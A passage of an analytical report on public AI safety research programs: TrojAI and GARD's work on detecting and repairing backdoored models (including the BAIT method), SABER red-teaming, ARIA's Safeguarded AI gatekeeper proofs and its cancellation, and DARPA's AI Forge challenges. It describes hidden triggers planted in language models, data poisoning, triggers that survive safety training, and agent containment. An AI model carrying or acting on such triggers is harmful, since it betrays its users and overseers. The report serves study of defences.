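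Clean models also caused problems for detectors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass, and a detector can mistake this natural shortcut for sabotage. An attacker might also exploit the shortcut as if it were a trojan. The line between clean and trojaned models was therefore less definite than the scoring implied, but this also made some detection methods useful for finding ordinary faults.

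IARPA extended the program in 2022 to include repair. The testers scored a repaired model by its "fidelity":

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal ability kept)

In a late-2024 snapshot of the leaderboard for language models, the best entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time on the models it had repaired. Another entry cut that rate to about 41 percent, but the models' score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell to 25 percent, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved.

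### From image classifiers to language models

DARPA issued its call for GARD in the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model. The call required every defense team to work on still images and on either audio or video, but made text optional. By the time the program wound down in 2024, language models had become the main concern in AI safety, and most of what GARD was designed to measure did not apply to them.

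An image classifier has one correct answer for each picture, so testers can measure how much an attack reduces its accuracy. A chatbot has many acceptable answers, and an attacker may want a harmful one that is factually accurate. The idea of a small change to the input is also hard to apply to chatbots, because an attacker can reword a request completely. General lessons about adaptive attackers still apply, but GARD's numerical results are now mainly of historical interest.

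TrojAI adjusted better because its testers designed each round during the program. They added language tasks in 2021. Meta's release of its LLaMA models in February 2023 gave researchers large language models to work on, and TrojAI held its first round on such models in April 2024.

A Purdue group won that round with a method called BAIT, which searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It starts a reply with each token in the model's vocabulary in turn and checks whether the model then assigns unusually high probability to one continuation, whatever the prompt. In the group's tests on a wider set of 125 models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted from smaller models.

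BAIT earned its perfect score in the competition on only 12 hidden models. If half of them contained triggers, a random ranking would be perfect about once in 924 tries, so the result was unlikely to be luck. But 12 models can't represent many kinds of sabotage. BAIT suits triggers that make a model produce a fixed sentence, and would be less suited to triggers that make it write insecure code or drop its safety training.

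A follow-up experiment showed how narrow the competition had been. NIST had accepted language models for the round only if their triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. The testers used a dozen rejected models with less reliable triggers to test the four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. The same change had barely affected detectors in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models. A less reliable trigger might still be good enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

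Even these language models had at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Reese and colleagues write that the program did not cover larger models, reasoning models or AI agents, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest systems.

### What outlasted the money

GARD's tools are public and include Armory, a platform for repeating tests of defenses, and APRICOT, a set of images for studying physical attacks on object detectors. The best known is probably the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defenses. Researchers began it outside the program, and DARPA later paid to extend it.

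DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA gave GARD tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. The article doesn't identify any fielded system that the tools protect.

Evidence of use by companies is weaker still. Intel's *Security in AI* demonstrates GARD toolkits for developers, but Intel led one of the program's teams. Google researchers helped develop some of the defenses and tools. Neither example shows that a company changed how it builds its main models.

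TrojAI left behind its datasets, including more than 28,000 models that NIST had trained but not used. The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offers them to the public with a warning about their quality. Kristopher Reese, the program's manager, told AFCEA of hopes that the work would lead to a commercial antivirus for AI models and that some teams might form companies. The final report names no such product and says the program engaged outside researchers less than IARPA had hoped. The speech evaluations of the 1990s were much better at attracting volunteers.

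Both programs trained students and produced many papers, but there is little public evidence of where the students went. It is hard to credit either program with starting its field. Academics described hidden triggers in 2017, and by 2019 they had published a method for reconstructing them that became the basis of TrojAI's most successful approach. Anthropic had its own reasons to study the problem when it and its collaborators showed in 2024 that safety training could fail to remove a trigger from a language model. IARPA's most distinctive contribution was probably its thousands of test models, because researchers who wanted to publish a new detector had little reason to build them for everyone else.

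### SABER and the return of the attacker

DARPA's next program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), paid for the attackers. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian presented the program, which is meant to build a model "AI red team" for the military, to applicants in March 2025. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had demonstrated most earlier attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and the conditions. Nobody knew how well these attacks would work on equipment in the field.

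According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency planned to form a single red team from the groups it selected. The test systems are a ground vehicle and a drone, each with more than one kind of sensor. DARPA will vary how much the team knows about the system it attacks, which should show how far a defender can rely on secrecy.

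SABER's red-teaming corrects GARD's main weakness, because people who are free to combine methods can adapt to whatever defense they find. A red team's failure doesn't guarantee that a system is secure, since the team may only have run out of time or ideas. SABER also concentrates on military vehicles, and DARPA left the robustness of frontier models to AI Forge. Findings about how to defeat military equipment are harder to publish than a software library, so SABER may do more for the armed forces than GARD did but have less influence on researchers elsewhere.

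## Britain's Safeguarded AI program, 2024–2027

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed Safeguarded AI, a program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up in 2023 on DARPA's model. He wanted AI systems to come with a safety guarantee that red-teaming cannot provide: a mathematical limit on the chance that they would cause harm. By 2026, ARIA had canceled the program's machine-learning work and shifted the program's focus from controlling physical systems to cybersecurity.

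ARIA's programme directors, as it calls its program managers, have much the same powers as DARPA's. They design a program, choose its teams and, with the agreement of the agency's leaders, can cancel large parts of it. Dalrymple expected the program's theorists to switch problems every quarter, or even every month, if that made sense. ARIA also requires each program to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", so a director has to consider from the start what would happen without the agency. But ARIA has no armed forces waiting to buy what its programs produce, so its directors must look harder for users.

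### A proof before deployment

In the program's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, criticized the two usual ways of checking a frontier model before its release. Evaluators put a limited set of questions to the model, but its users will ask other questions and connect it to software that no evaluator tried. Red teams are more inventive but can't try everything either. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form:

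for every plausible starting condition, probability of harm ≤ p

There may be infinitely many starting conditions, so this would take a proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a safety guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable and how likely they are allowed to be. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

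Dalrymple thought the world was too complicated for people to describe it all by hand, so the plan used frontier AI at each stage:

1. AI assistants help experts write the world model and the specification. People review every change, as programmers review one another's code.
2. Engineers adapt a frontier model into a controller for one particular job, in a form that is easier to analyze.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
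4. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. The operator deploys the controller only if the proof is valid.

ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper. As with other machine-checked proofs, people don't have to trust the AI that finds the proof, but they do have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification.

### Balancing a grid

Dalrymple favored applications such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. One version of the plan checks every action the controller takes while it is running, and a small hypothetical grid illustrates how this could work.

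The grid has a gas plant and a battery. The battery covers the gap between demand and the plant's output, up to 30 megawatts (MW), and a larger gap causes a blackout. Each minute an AI controller adjusts the plant to save fuel. A simple backup controller can take over and raise the plant's output by 12 MW a minute. In the world model, the probability that demand rises by more than 10 MW in any given minute is 1 in 20 million.

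Before each action, the verifier calculates the largest gap that could follow:

largest gap = current gap − increase in the plant's output + 10 MW

If the current gap is 14 MW, the results are:

| Action | Largest gap a minute later | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts output by 5 MW | 14 + 5 + 10 = 29 MW | Allow |
| AI cuts output by 8 MW | 14 + 8 + 10 = 32 MW | Refuse and use the backup |
| Backup raises output by 12 MW | 14 − 12 + 10 = 12 MW | Safe |

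An allowed action never leaves a gap above 30 MW. Even from 30 MW, the backup would bring the gap to at most 30 − 12 + 10 = 28 MW, so it can always take over safely, whatever the AI proposes. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only the actions it proposes.

A blackout now requires an unusually fast rise in demand. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance of a blackout on any day is at most 1,440 / 20,000,000, or about 0.00007. This is below 1 in 10,000, the limit in one of Dalrymple's sample specifications. Over a year, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.6 percent, so a specification has to state the period it covers.

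The proof is correct, but the model leaves out how much energy the battery holds. If the battery runs flat, the town has a blackout that the proof doesn't cover. An engineer would spot this omission on a grid with two components, but it would be much easier to miss something on a national grid, which also keeps changing. Dalrymple's list of possible applications included keeping network models up to date as households install solar panels.

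The sample specification counts a harm only if the person would have escaped it had the AI done nothing. This test is sensible for a warehouse robot but not for a power plant controller. If nobody adjusts a power plant, there may be a blackout, so a controller that let the blackout happen would meet the specification. Engineers would need a better baseline, such as what the existing control room would have done.

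### Three areas and three objections

ARIA backed the program with £59 million. Dalrymple knew that many researchers considered the approach impossible or impractical, and designed each of the three technical areas to answer an objection:

| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications |
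| 2. Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification could not compete | A controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
| 3. Applications | The economy would adopt ordinary AI anyway | An organization that uses a safeguarded system in practice |

In the first area, ARIA funded 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. The University of Oxford said one grant it received was worth £682,000. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised another £14.2 million for software teams to build the platform and its interfaces. In the third area, nine teams were working on possible applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people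 who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. The largest single award, £18 million to a nonprofit, would have been in the second area.

Dalrymple's larger aim was to change how companies and governments used frontier AI. The thesis included a simplified game-theory model of whether they would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. In the model, the agreement was stable if the whole process took less than about 15 years and gave the participants more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. This result depends heavily on the participants believing that unconstrained AI is dangerous, because a company that thought the danger was small would have little reason to give up the rest of that value.

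The first objection, about specifying real-world safety, is the most serious. Dalrymple replied, in part, that a world model need not be exact. Engineers who do not know the probability of an event can give a range and prove that the system is safe across all of it. The operator can also check incoming data for signs that the model no longer matches reality. These methods address uncertainty about known quantities well, but they help less with a mechanism that nobody put in the model, such as the flat battery, because monitoring may reveal its effects too late to act.

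Dalrymple also wanted early applications that scientists already understood and that were not too sensitive to their starting conditions. This was a sensible way to begin, but it excludes much of what worries people about general-purpose AI. People would learn very little from a proven grid controller about whether a chatbot might manipulate its users. Dalrymple answered that narrow systems could still be worth billions of pounds and could eventually help defend people against dangerous AI. Dalrymple thus implicitly conceded that the guarantee would apply only to systems inside the gatekeeper, so its effect on overall safety would depend on how many developers agreed to use one.

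### The cancellation and the new thesis

The program's second area began with up to five teams, which had three and a half months to write full proposals for the £18 million award. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that probably none of the teams would win. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. Dalrymple now thought that many of the abilities that the award was meant to fund a nonprofit to develop would "come online soon by default".

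Rowstron replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple recalled in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that stopping so close to the deadline had not occurred to him. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, agreed during a call. ARIA moved the £18 million into the first area and widened its toolkit to cover software, hardware and systems of many AI agents.

In early 2026, Ammann became programme director and Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser. ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, though it let the existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, explains that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If companies had kept such models back, a gatekeeper could have offered customers a safer way to use them than a general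 chatbot, but it has much less appeal if customers can already use the models without one. ARIA's practical point is reasonable, although "falsified" is a strong word for a hypothesis about what might happen.

In May 2026 Ammann gave the program a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, which states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The program would instead focus on "societal resilience", helping to protect the systems people rely on from attacks, including those by AI. Dalrymple had wanted this too, but as one benefit of a plan to change how the world deployed AI. Ammann merged the remaining work into two areas, tooling and applications, and kept the end date of late 2027.

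### Eight cybersecurity projects

Ammann explained the choice of cybersecurity in an open letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). AI models that find software bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders must also install a fix on every affected system. Each fix removes only one bug, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them.

Computer security also avoids the grid's worst modeling problem, because people designed the computer and can in principle describe everything a program running on it could do. DARPA's HACMS program had shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical leaks of information from the hardware. It estimates that attacks through code alone account for 30 to 40 percent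 of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

The call offered £20 million and planned for three to six building teams and one red team. ARIA eventually committed £22 million to eight projects, on subjects that include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call asked teams to work in eight-week sprints:

- For six weeks, each team builds a piece of software and proves its main security properties.
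- For one week, the red team attacks the results.
- In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and agree on the next target with ARIA.

This schedule lets Ammann raise the program's ambitions every two months as AI improves, which suits a field where a three-year plan can go out of date within a year. It also leaves ARIA's red team only one week to attack every team's software, whereas HACMS gave its attackers six weeks for each round. The comparison is not exact, because ARIA's red team can watch the builders throughout and use AI, but surviving one week is still a fairly weak test.

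ARIA expected each team to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. Eight sprints would fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computing could cost £1.6 million per team, roughly half of a typical award. Much of this money will probably go toward commercial AI models from the companies whose behavior the program once hoped to change.

### Whether the director or the companies set the course

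The cancellation is easy to defend as good management. Less than a year later, Anthropic published its proofs about open-source libraries, and the work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A new nonprofit working on AI for writing proofs would probably have fallen behind before it hired its staff. By canceling, ARIA avoided committing nearly a third of the program's budget to it. By contrast, DARPA's Strategic Computing managers kept their autonomous vehicle on a demonstration schedule for years after its problems were clear.

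Stopping the selection early mainly saved the applicants and reviewers some work. ARIA would probably have kept the £18 million anyway, because Dalrymple already expected to reject every applicant. Rowstron deserves part of the credit for stopping early, since Dalrymple had been ready to complete the selection.

Dalrymple's argument that AI companies would do the work by default was also stronger for proofs and code than for the rest of it. Besides searching for proofs, the nonprofit was supposed to model physical systems and train controllers in a form that a verifier could check. AI companies have obvious reasons to build models that are good at proofs and code, but much less reason to make a grid controller easy to certify. When ARIA dropped the second round of physical applications as well, it gave up its main tests of two of Dalrymple's three objections. The new thesis still lists energy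 and transport as later targets, but Ammann had not decided whether to hold another call for applications in 2027.

The program looks much less successful as an attempt to steer frontier AI. Dalrymple wanted to persuade the world to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. Companies released stronger models without them, and ARIA changed its plans in response. Like Joshua Elliott when he switched to large language models at DARPA, Dalrymple followed the field. It would be unfair to blame ARIA for failing to win an international agreement with £59 million. But by ARIA's own account, the program dropped parts of its plan because of frontier progress, and its directors chose what to do instead.

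Dalrymple still hoped that AI companies would use the toolkit, which ARIA plans to release as open source. The companies need difficult tasks for training their models, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. There seems to be no public evidence that a frontier company has trained a model with the toolkit. For their own verification work, Anthropic partnered with Theorem, a private company, and Google DeepMind used its own agents. The project on containing AI agents may have the best chance of reaching these companies, since they need reliable containment.

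The program's influence is easier to see among academics. In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead separate theory projects, published a joint paper on the mathematics of combining stability proofs. This is encouraging because Dalrymple had planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work, but the two were already working on closely related mathematics. Some of the other research may be existing work described in new terms. The University of Oxford describes one of its projects as building on an "established area", and a title such as *Profunctors: A unified semantics for safeguarded AI* could describe mathematics that its author would have pursued anyway. Seven of the 22 theory projects have already closed, and those researchers' next projects will provide the first real evidence of whether ARIA changed the direction of their research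 or only funded it.

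## AI Forge, DARPA's 2026 program for interpretability and robustness

DARPA involved AI companies before deciding what to fund, whereas ARIA planned its program first and adjusted it as the companies advanced. AI Forge is meant to pay university teams for year-long projects on problems that companies and defense agencies chose together, and to give those teams computing power and models that few universities could afford. It has no published results yet, so the evidence is mostly about its design.

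### From one sentence to fifteen challenges

The program began as one sentence in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which DARPA reproduces in a footnote to its guide for universities. The sentence lists NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as partners. CAISI is part of NIST, the measurement agency that scored DARPA's speech systems. DARPA's managers usually have to persuade the agency's leaders to back a program idea, but here the White House had already chosen the subjects and the lead agency.

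In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, which its public documents don't name, and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. DARPA says they reached a consensus on the most important problems.

That May, DARPA renamed the office that runs AI Forge the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), the name of Licklider's old office. Its director, Patrick Lincoln, said in the announcement that the office was "building on the legacy of the original IPTO" (DARPA, 2026). On the same day, DARPA also renamed the microelectronics office that Fuchs studied, which is now the Multi X Office.

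DARPA published its first list of challenges on June 1, with five for each of the plan's three subjects. Each challenge has a "driving question" and some background but no numerical target like those DARPA set for GARD.

The most ambitious interpretability challenge is to determine which mechanism inside a model produced a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. An explanation such as "this feature mattered" shows only a correlation. Another challenge is to trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the model. DARPA also wants to automate explanations, but it warns that this could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives". In 2016 its Explainable AI program had suggested that systems might "rationalize" plausible explanations, so the agency seems to have accepted the main criticism of that program.

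The robustness challenges continue the work of GARD and TrojAI. DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee the integrity of training data gathered from the whole internet, because a small, fixed number of planted files may be enough to create a hidden trigger. It therefore asks for ways to limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence a model, and for tests that reveal a trigger's effects even if nobody finds the files. Other challenges deal with AI attackers that probe a system thousands of times a second, groups of agents in which an attacker controls some members, and systems that keep learning after deployment. The last challenge is to develop benchmarks credible enough to support certification. DARPA now wants teams to test defenses against attackers who adapt, which GARD's rules had largely failed to ensure.

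### Choosing and running a project

Matthew Marge, the program manager, shares authority with several other groups. In the August slides by Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*, DARPA leads a governing council and NSF is co-lead. Frontier AI companies form a scientific advisory board, and a second board represents national security agencies. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the administration. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a guide by the company that runs the program's website, describes the process:

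1. Riverside Research sends a call for abstracts to the universities that have joined the program's forum.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. The council invites some of the teams to a pitch day, where a lead researcher presents the project.
4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. Each team works for twelve months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

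The first cycle capped a project's budget at $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. In June, DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), had mentioned $750,000 to $3 million or more per project and "several" awards a year. Six awards a year at the first cycle's cap would cost $9 million, about half of the Explainable AI program's 2018 budget.

That sum leaves out computing, which may be the most valuable part of the offer. Teams estimate how much cloud computing and model use they need, and these costs don't count toward the cap. Marge's slides list credits for frontier models among the program's resources, apparently from the companies. It's unclear from the public documents whether researchers will have access to the models' internal activity, which interpretability methods such as sparse autoencoders need. Paying customers normally see only a model's output. Without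 deeper access, teams would have to study openly available models or choose problems they can investigate using only the models' output.

Lead researchers must be U.S. citizens or permanent residents, and the principal lead must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project. Other foreign researchers can take part if the government approves them before the pitch phase. National laboratories and federally funded research centers cannot participate. Teams should release their work under a permissive open-source license, such as Apache 2.0, so that companies and other researchers can use it freely.

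Limiting each university to one abstract probably saves the council a lot of reading, but it suits the field badly. A university with five strong interpretability groups gets one entry, the same as a university with none, and if it submits several abstracts, the council considers only the first that meets the rules. In late August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, including MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon but not Stanford, Princeton or the University of Washington, where researchers developed LIME. Researchers at unlisted universities can still join another university's team. "Participating" may also mean little more than having answered DARPA's request in June, since the agency received almost the same number of responses.

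The awards are also much shorter than many from Licklider's office. A twelve-month award covers only part of a doctorate, so a professor who moves students onto a new problem will need to find other money for them. DARPA also plans to revise its challenges every six months, or about twice during a project. This is a reasonable response to how fast AI changes, but it gives researchers little assurance that DARPA will still care about their problem when they have made progress on it.

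### The second list

In the fall DARPA replaced the fifteen challenges with nine and added a fourth area, AI assurance. Assurance means evidence that justifies trusting a system for a particular job. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the new challenges. Six of them, in paraphrase, compare with the June list as follows:

| Area | June 2026 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
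| Interpretability | Causal explanations; long-run failures; automated explanations; AI agents; AI for science | Predict failures as they emerge; establish what caused them |
| Robustness | Corrupted training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Keep a mission going against adaptive attackers; keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption |
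| Assurance | Not a separate area | Verify scientific results from AI that exceeds human experts; keep the case for trusting a system up to date |

The other three challenges concern control.

Much of the assurance area consists of challenges rearranged from the June list. That list already had a challenge on evaluating AI systems that do science, which DARPA had placed under interpretability, and another on tests that predict how an agent will perform in the field.

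The change to interpretability may matter more. In June DARPA mainly asked how to explain what a model does. It now asks first whether people can detect a failure early enough to act. That is easier to measure, because researchers can count the failures a monitor catches and the false alarms it raises. It is also closer to the kind of target that worked for speech recognition. But a team could meet the first interpretability challenge with a good statistical warning system and leave to others the harder scientific question of why the model was about to fail.

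Neither list includes a common task like those in DARPA's speech programs. AI Forge's teams work on different problems, one of which has been inventing credible benchmarks. Until such benchmarks exist, the council will have to compare a project on hidden triggers with one on AI agents by judgment and by how convincing the demonstrations are. Demonstrations can distort research, as they did with the autonomous land vehicle, but a single one at the end of the year should do less harm than a series.

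### Who sets the agenda

White House officials chose the program's original subjects, and DARPA later consulted them about the details. Companies and agencies agreed on the challenges. Universities, which will do the research, were brought in last. DARPA's request in June asked them to describe their strengths and rank the three areas by interest, but not to propose other problems. University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* shows that the research office there prepared its answer by looking for staff whose work already fitted the program. That was the obvious way to respond, so the nearly 130 responses are evidence of what universities were already doing, not of any change in direction.

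Marge therefore seems to have less freedom than most of the managers in the earlier cases, but can still shape the program through DARPA's lead role on the council and the regular revision of the list.

DARPA's stated aim of helping to steer "the broader AI community" depends on frontier AI companies taking up the research. Marge argues in slides that "the market will not solve this organically". DARPA hopes that university teams will take the early risks and "create viable pathways for frontier AI companies to invest in these research directions". DARPA's microelectronics managers had tried something similar with IBM and silicon-germanium.

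However, eight of those companies helped choose the directions. Some may already have planned to work on these problems, in which case AI Forge would add to the amount of research without changing its direction. Others may have wanted someone else to do the work, and would then be steering the universities through DARPA. That could still produce useful research, since companies know where their models fail. But a list acceptable to eight competitors and more than fifteen agencies probably leaves out questions that some of them would find awkward. There is no public record of what the workshop rejected.

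DARPA's claim that industry neglects these problems is also truer of some problems than of others. A company that sells AI agents has strong commercial reasons to stop attackers from hijacking them. The Pentagon expects companies to do part of this work anyway. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said they had a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026), published four days after the program's launch. Public money would probably make more difference where companies have few paying customers, such as in causal explanations for military operators or benchmarks strict enough for certification.

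### Where defense aims and AI safety part

Much of the program would be useful to anyone worried about AI, since a hidden trigger or a misleading explanation is as dangerous in a hospital as in an army. The office's official purpose also includes reducing "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests", according to DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*. The teams are supposed to publish their software openly, so civilian researchers should benefit even when the original example is military.

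The two aims differ over which systems people should build. DARPA assumes that military AI must act "at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight", and asks how to make such systems dependable. Many safety researchers would first ask whether anyone should deploy a system that people cannot supervise. A military planner can answer that an enemy may deploy one anyway. That is a serious argument for doing the research, but it also makes the research less likely to lead to a decision not to build the system.

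The June challenge on continual learning shows the difference most clearly. A system that keeps learning in the field can adapt to an enemy's new tactics, but the enemy can also feed it corrupted data. DARPA holds that the benefits "outweigh the risks", so researchers must find ways to secure such systems. A safety researcher could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion, because once the system learns something new, it is no longer the model that evaluators tested. The second list has no separate heading for continual learning, although its robustness challenges are broad enough to include it.

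DARPA also wants systems to keep working while under attack. Soldiers may depend on a system at the moment it fails, whereas a company that finds a fault in a chatbot can withdraw it for a week and lose some revenue. Research on recovering from an attack would also help hospitals and power grids. But if teams have to preserve "mission performance", they may neglect the simplest safety measure, switching the system off.

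Reliability can also conflict with safety more directly. A reliable targeting system does what its operators intend, which may be terrible for the people it targets. Interpretability and robustness don't determine whose intentions a system should serve. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF said in the agency's announcement that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities for the benefit of U.S. national security". People who think AI capabilities are already growing too fast would not consider that a safety goal.

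None of the fifteen June challenges deals with chatbots that harm vulnerable users or with members of the public who use AI to cause harm. Schmidt Sciences, a civilian funder, starts its research agenda with what counts as misalignment and how much of it exists today, then turns to what causes it and how it changes as models grow. DARPA's challenges touch on these questions but mostly concern how to detect, explain or contain a failure in use. Research under the civilian agenda seems more likely to show whether the next generation of models will be harder to control, while DARPA's seems more likely to produce a usable tool within a year or two.

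### Awards, money and company participation

DARPA does not seem to have announced any awards. In late August the program's website showed no active projects and no published outcomes. In late November it still listed October 23 as the release date for the next schedule. Projects may have started without an announcement, but none could have completed its twelve months. DARPA has not published a total budget for the program.

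The companies' role is just as unclear. In June DARPA wrote that it would share universities' responses with company representatives "upon their future participation in the forum", so the companies that attended the workshop had not committed to anything further. By late August the website named government sponsors and universities but no AI company. DARPA tells companies that they will gain "national security credibility" and a chance to shape how people verify future AI systems. Marge's slides also appear to offer them intellectual property, early software, recruits and help with security clearances. Under an open license the intellectual property would be available to everyone, so the recruits and clearances are probably the stronger attractions.

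The program depends on companies lending their models, and a dispute with the Pentagon could make them less willing to do so. DARPA's public documents about AI Forge don't mention any such dispute or any company's withdrawal. They also don't name the companies, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if one had left.

After the president ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence", DARPA began listing the program as SI Forge. The Pentagon's AI office, one of the program's sponsors, also got a new name and website. Experts have urged the Pentagon to publish as much about the office as it did before the name change (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). If it doesn't, people outside the government may struggle to find out whether the office ever uses what the university teams produce.

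## What it costs to make researchers change direction

AI Forge's first cycle offered university teams up to $1.5 million for a year's work on one of DARPA's problems. That money might lead a professor to take up a new subject, or only pay for work on one already chosen. The history of DARPA's programs can't settle which, since much of it comes from interviews with participants. Economists have tried to measure the effect among biomedical scientists, small military contractors and energy researchers, using records of who applied for money, how reviewers scored them and what they did next. Their results apply to AI only by analogy.

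### The NIH's targeted calls

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves. It also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2–3 million each for a narrow topic such as pediatric brain tumors. NIH staff say they use these calls largely to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Myers used the calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on (*The Elasticity of Science*, 2020).

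Myers first needed to know how far each call would take each scientist from their earlier work. An algorithm that estimates whether a reader of one biomedical article would be interested in another provided the measure. It gives every topic in a document a weight:

weight = λ × √(1/f)

Here f is how common the topic is across all documents, and λ depends on how often this document mentions it. To compare two documents, the algorithm multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the results. Rare topics therefore count for much more than common ones. Other things being equal, a shared topic that appears in one document in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to the similarity as one that appears in one in 100.

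Myers then examined about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call and found that the scientist applied in about 1 in 1,800 of them. The effect of money is hard to isolate because a larger call also attracts more rivals, which discourages some applicants. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying, added up the predictions to estimate how many rivals each scientist would expect, and included that estimate in the final model.

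Similarity still mattered far more than money. In one version of the model, raising a call's funding by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) increased a scientist's chance of applying by about 4 in 10,000, while the same increase in similarity raised it by more than 17 in 10,000. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

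Myers estimates that a scientist would want about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Most people outside the scientist's field would not consider a shift that small a change of direction. In one of the appendix's examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. A project one standard deviation further away would be a test, also in rhesus monkeys, of a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV.

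The fourfold ratio is safer to use than any dollar figure because it appears in both a draft of the study and the published appendix. The draft's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the fourfold increase at an extra $1 million a year. Myers, in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a blog post about the study, estimated that a 30 percent change in a scientist's work would take roughly $4 million, more than any of the NIH's common grants. The published abstract has no dollar figure, only the statement that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

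### What the estimate implies for one group

Suppose a research group could apply for a $500,000 grant to continue its present work, with a 20 percent chance of winning. Its expected funding is 0.2 × $500,000, or $100,000. If Myers's ratio holds, the group would need expected funding of about $400,000 before it was equally willing to apply for a topic one standard deviation further away. A funder could make several offers:

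| Grant for the new topic | Chance of winning | Expected funding | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | $200,000 | No |
| $2 million | 20% | $400,000 | Just |
| $1.5 million (AI Forge's cap) | 27% | about $400,000 | Just |
| $400,000 | 100% | $400,000 | Just |

The group's figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that researchers care only about expected money. But it shows that a manager can attract researchers by making funding more certain as well as by offering more of it. Licklider's office could phone a researcher and all but promise the money, so it could probably redirect people for much less than an open competition would have had to offer.

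Getting researchers to switch to some AI topics may cost less than the NIH paid. Its staff deliberately chose subjects that scientists had neglected, and it was probably harder to persuade researchers to work on those than it would be for interpretability, which many already find attractive.

A bigger problem for anyone hoping to steer research is that the researchers most likely to answer a call are those whose work already resembles it. A manager may therefore receive many strong applications but change researchers' direction very little. In a related finding about research grants in general, Myers and Tham (2023) found that a grant's design affects who applies more than how the winners then do their research.

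### What happened after the award

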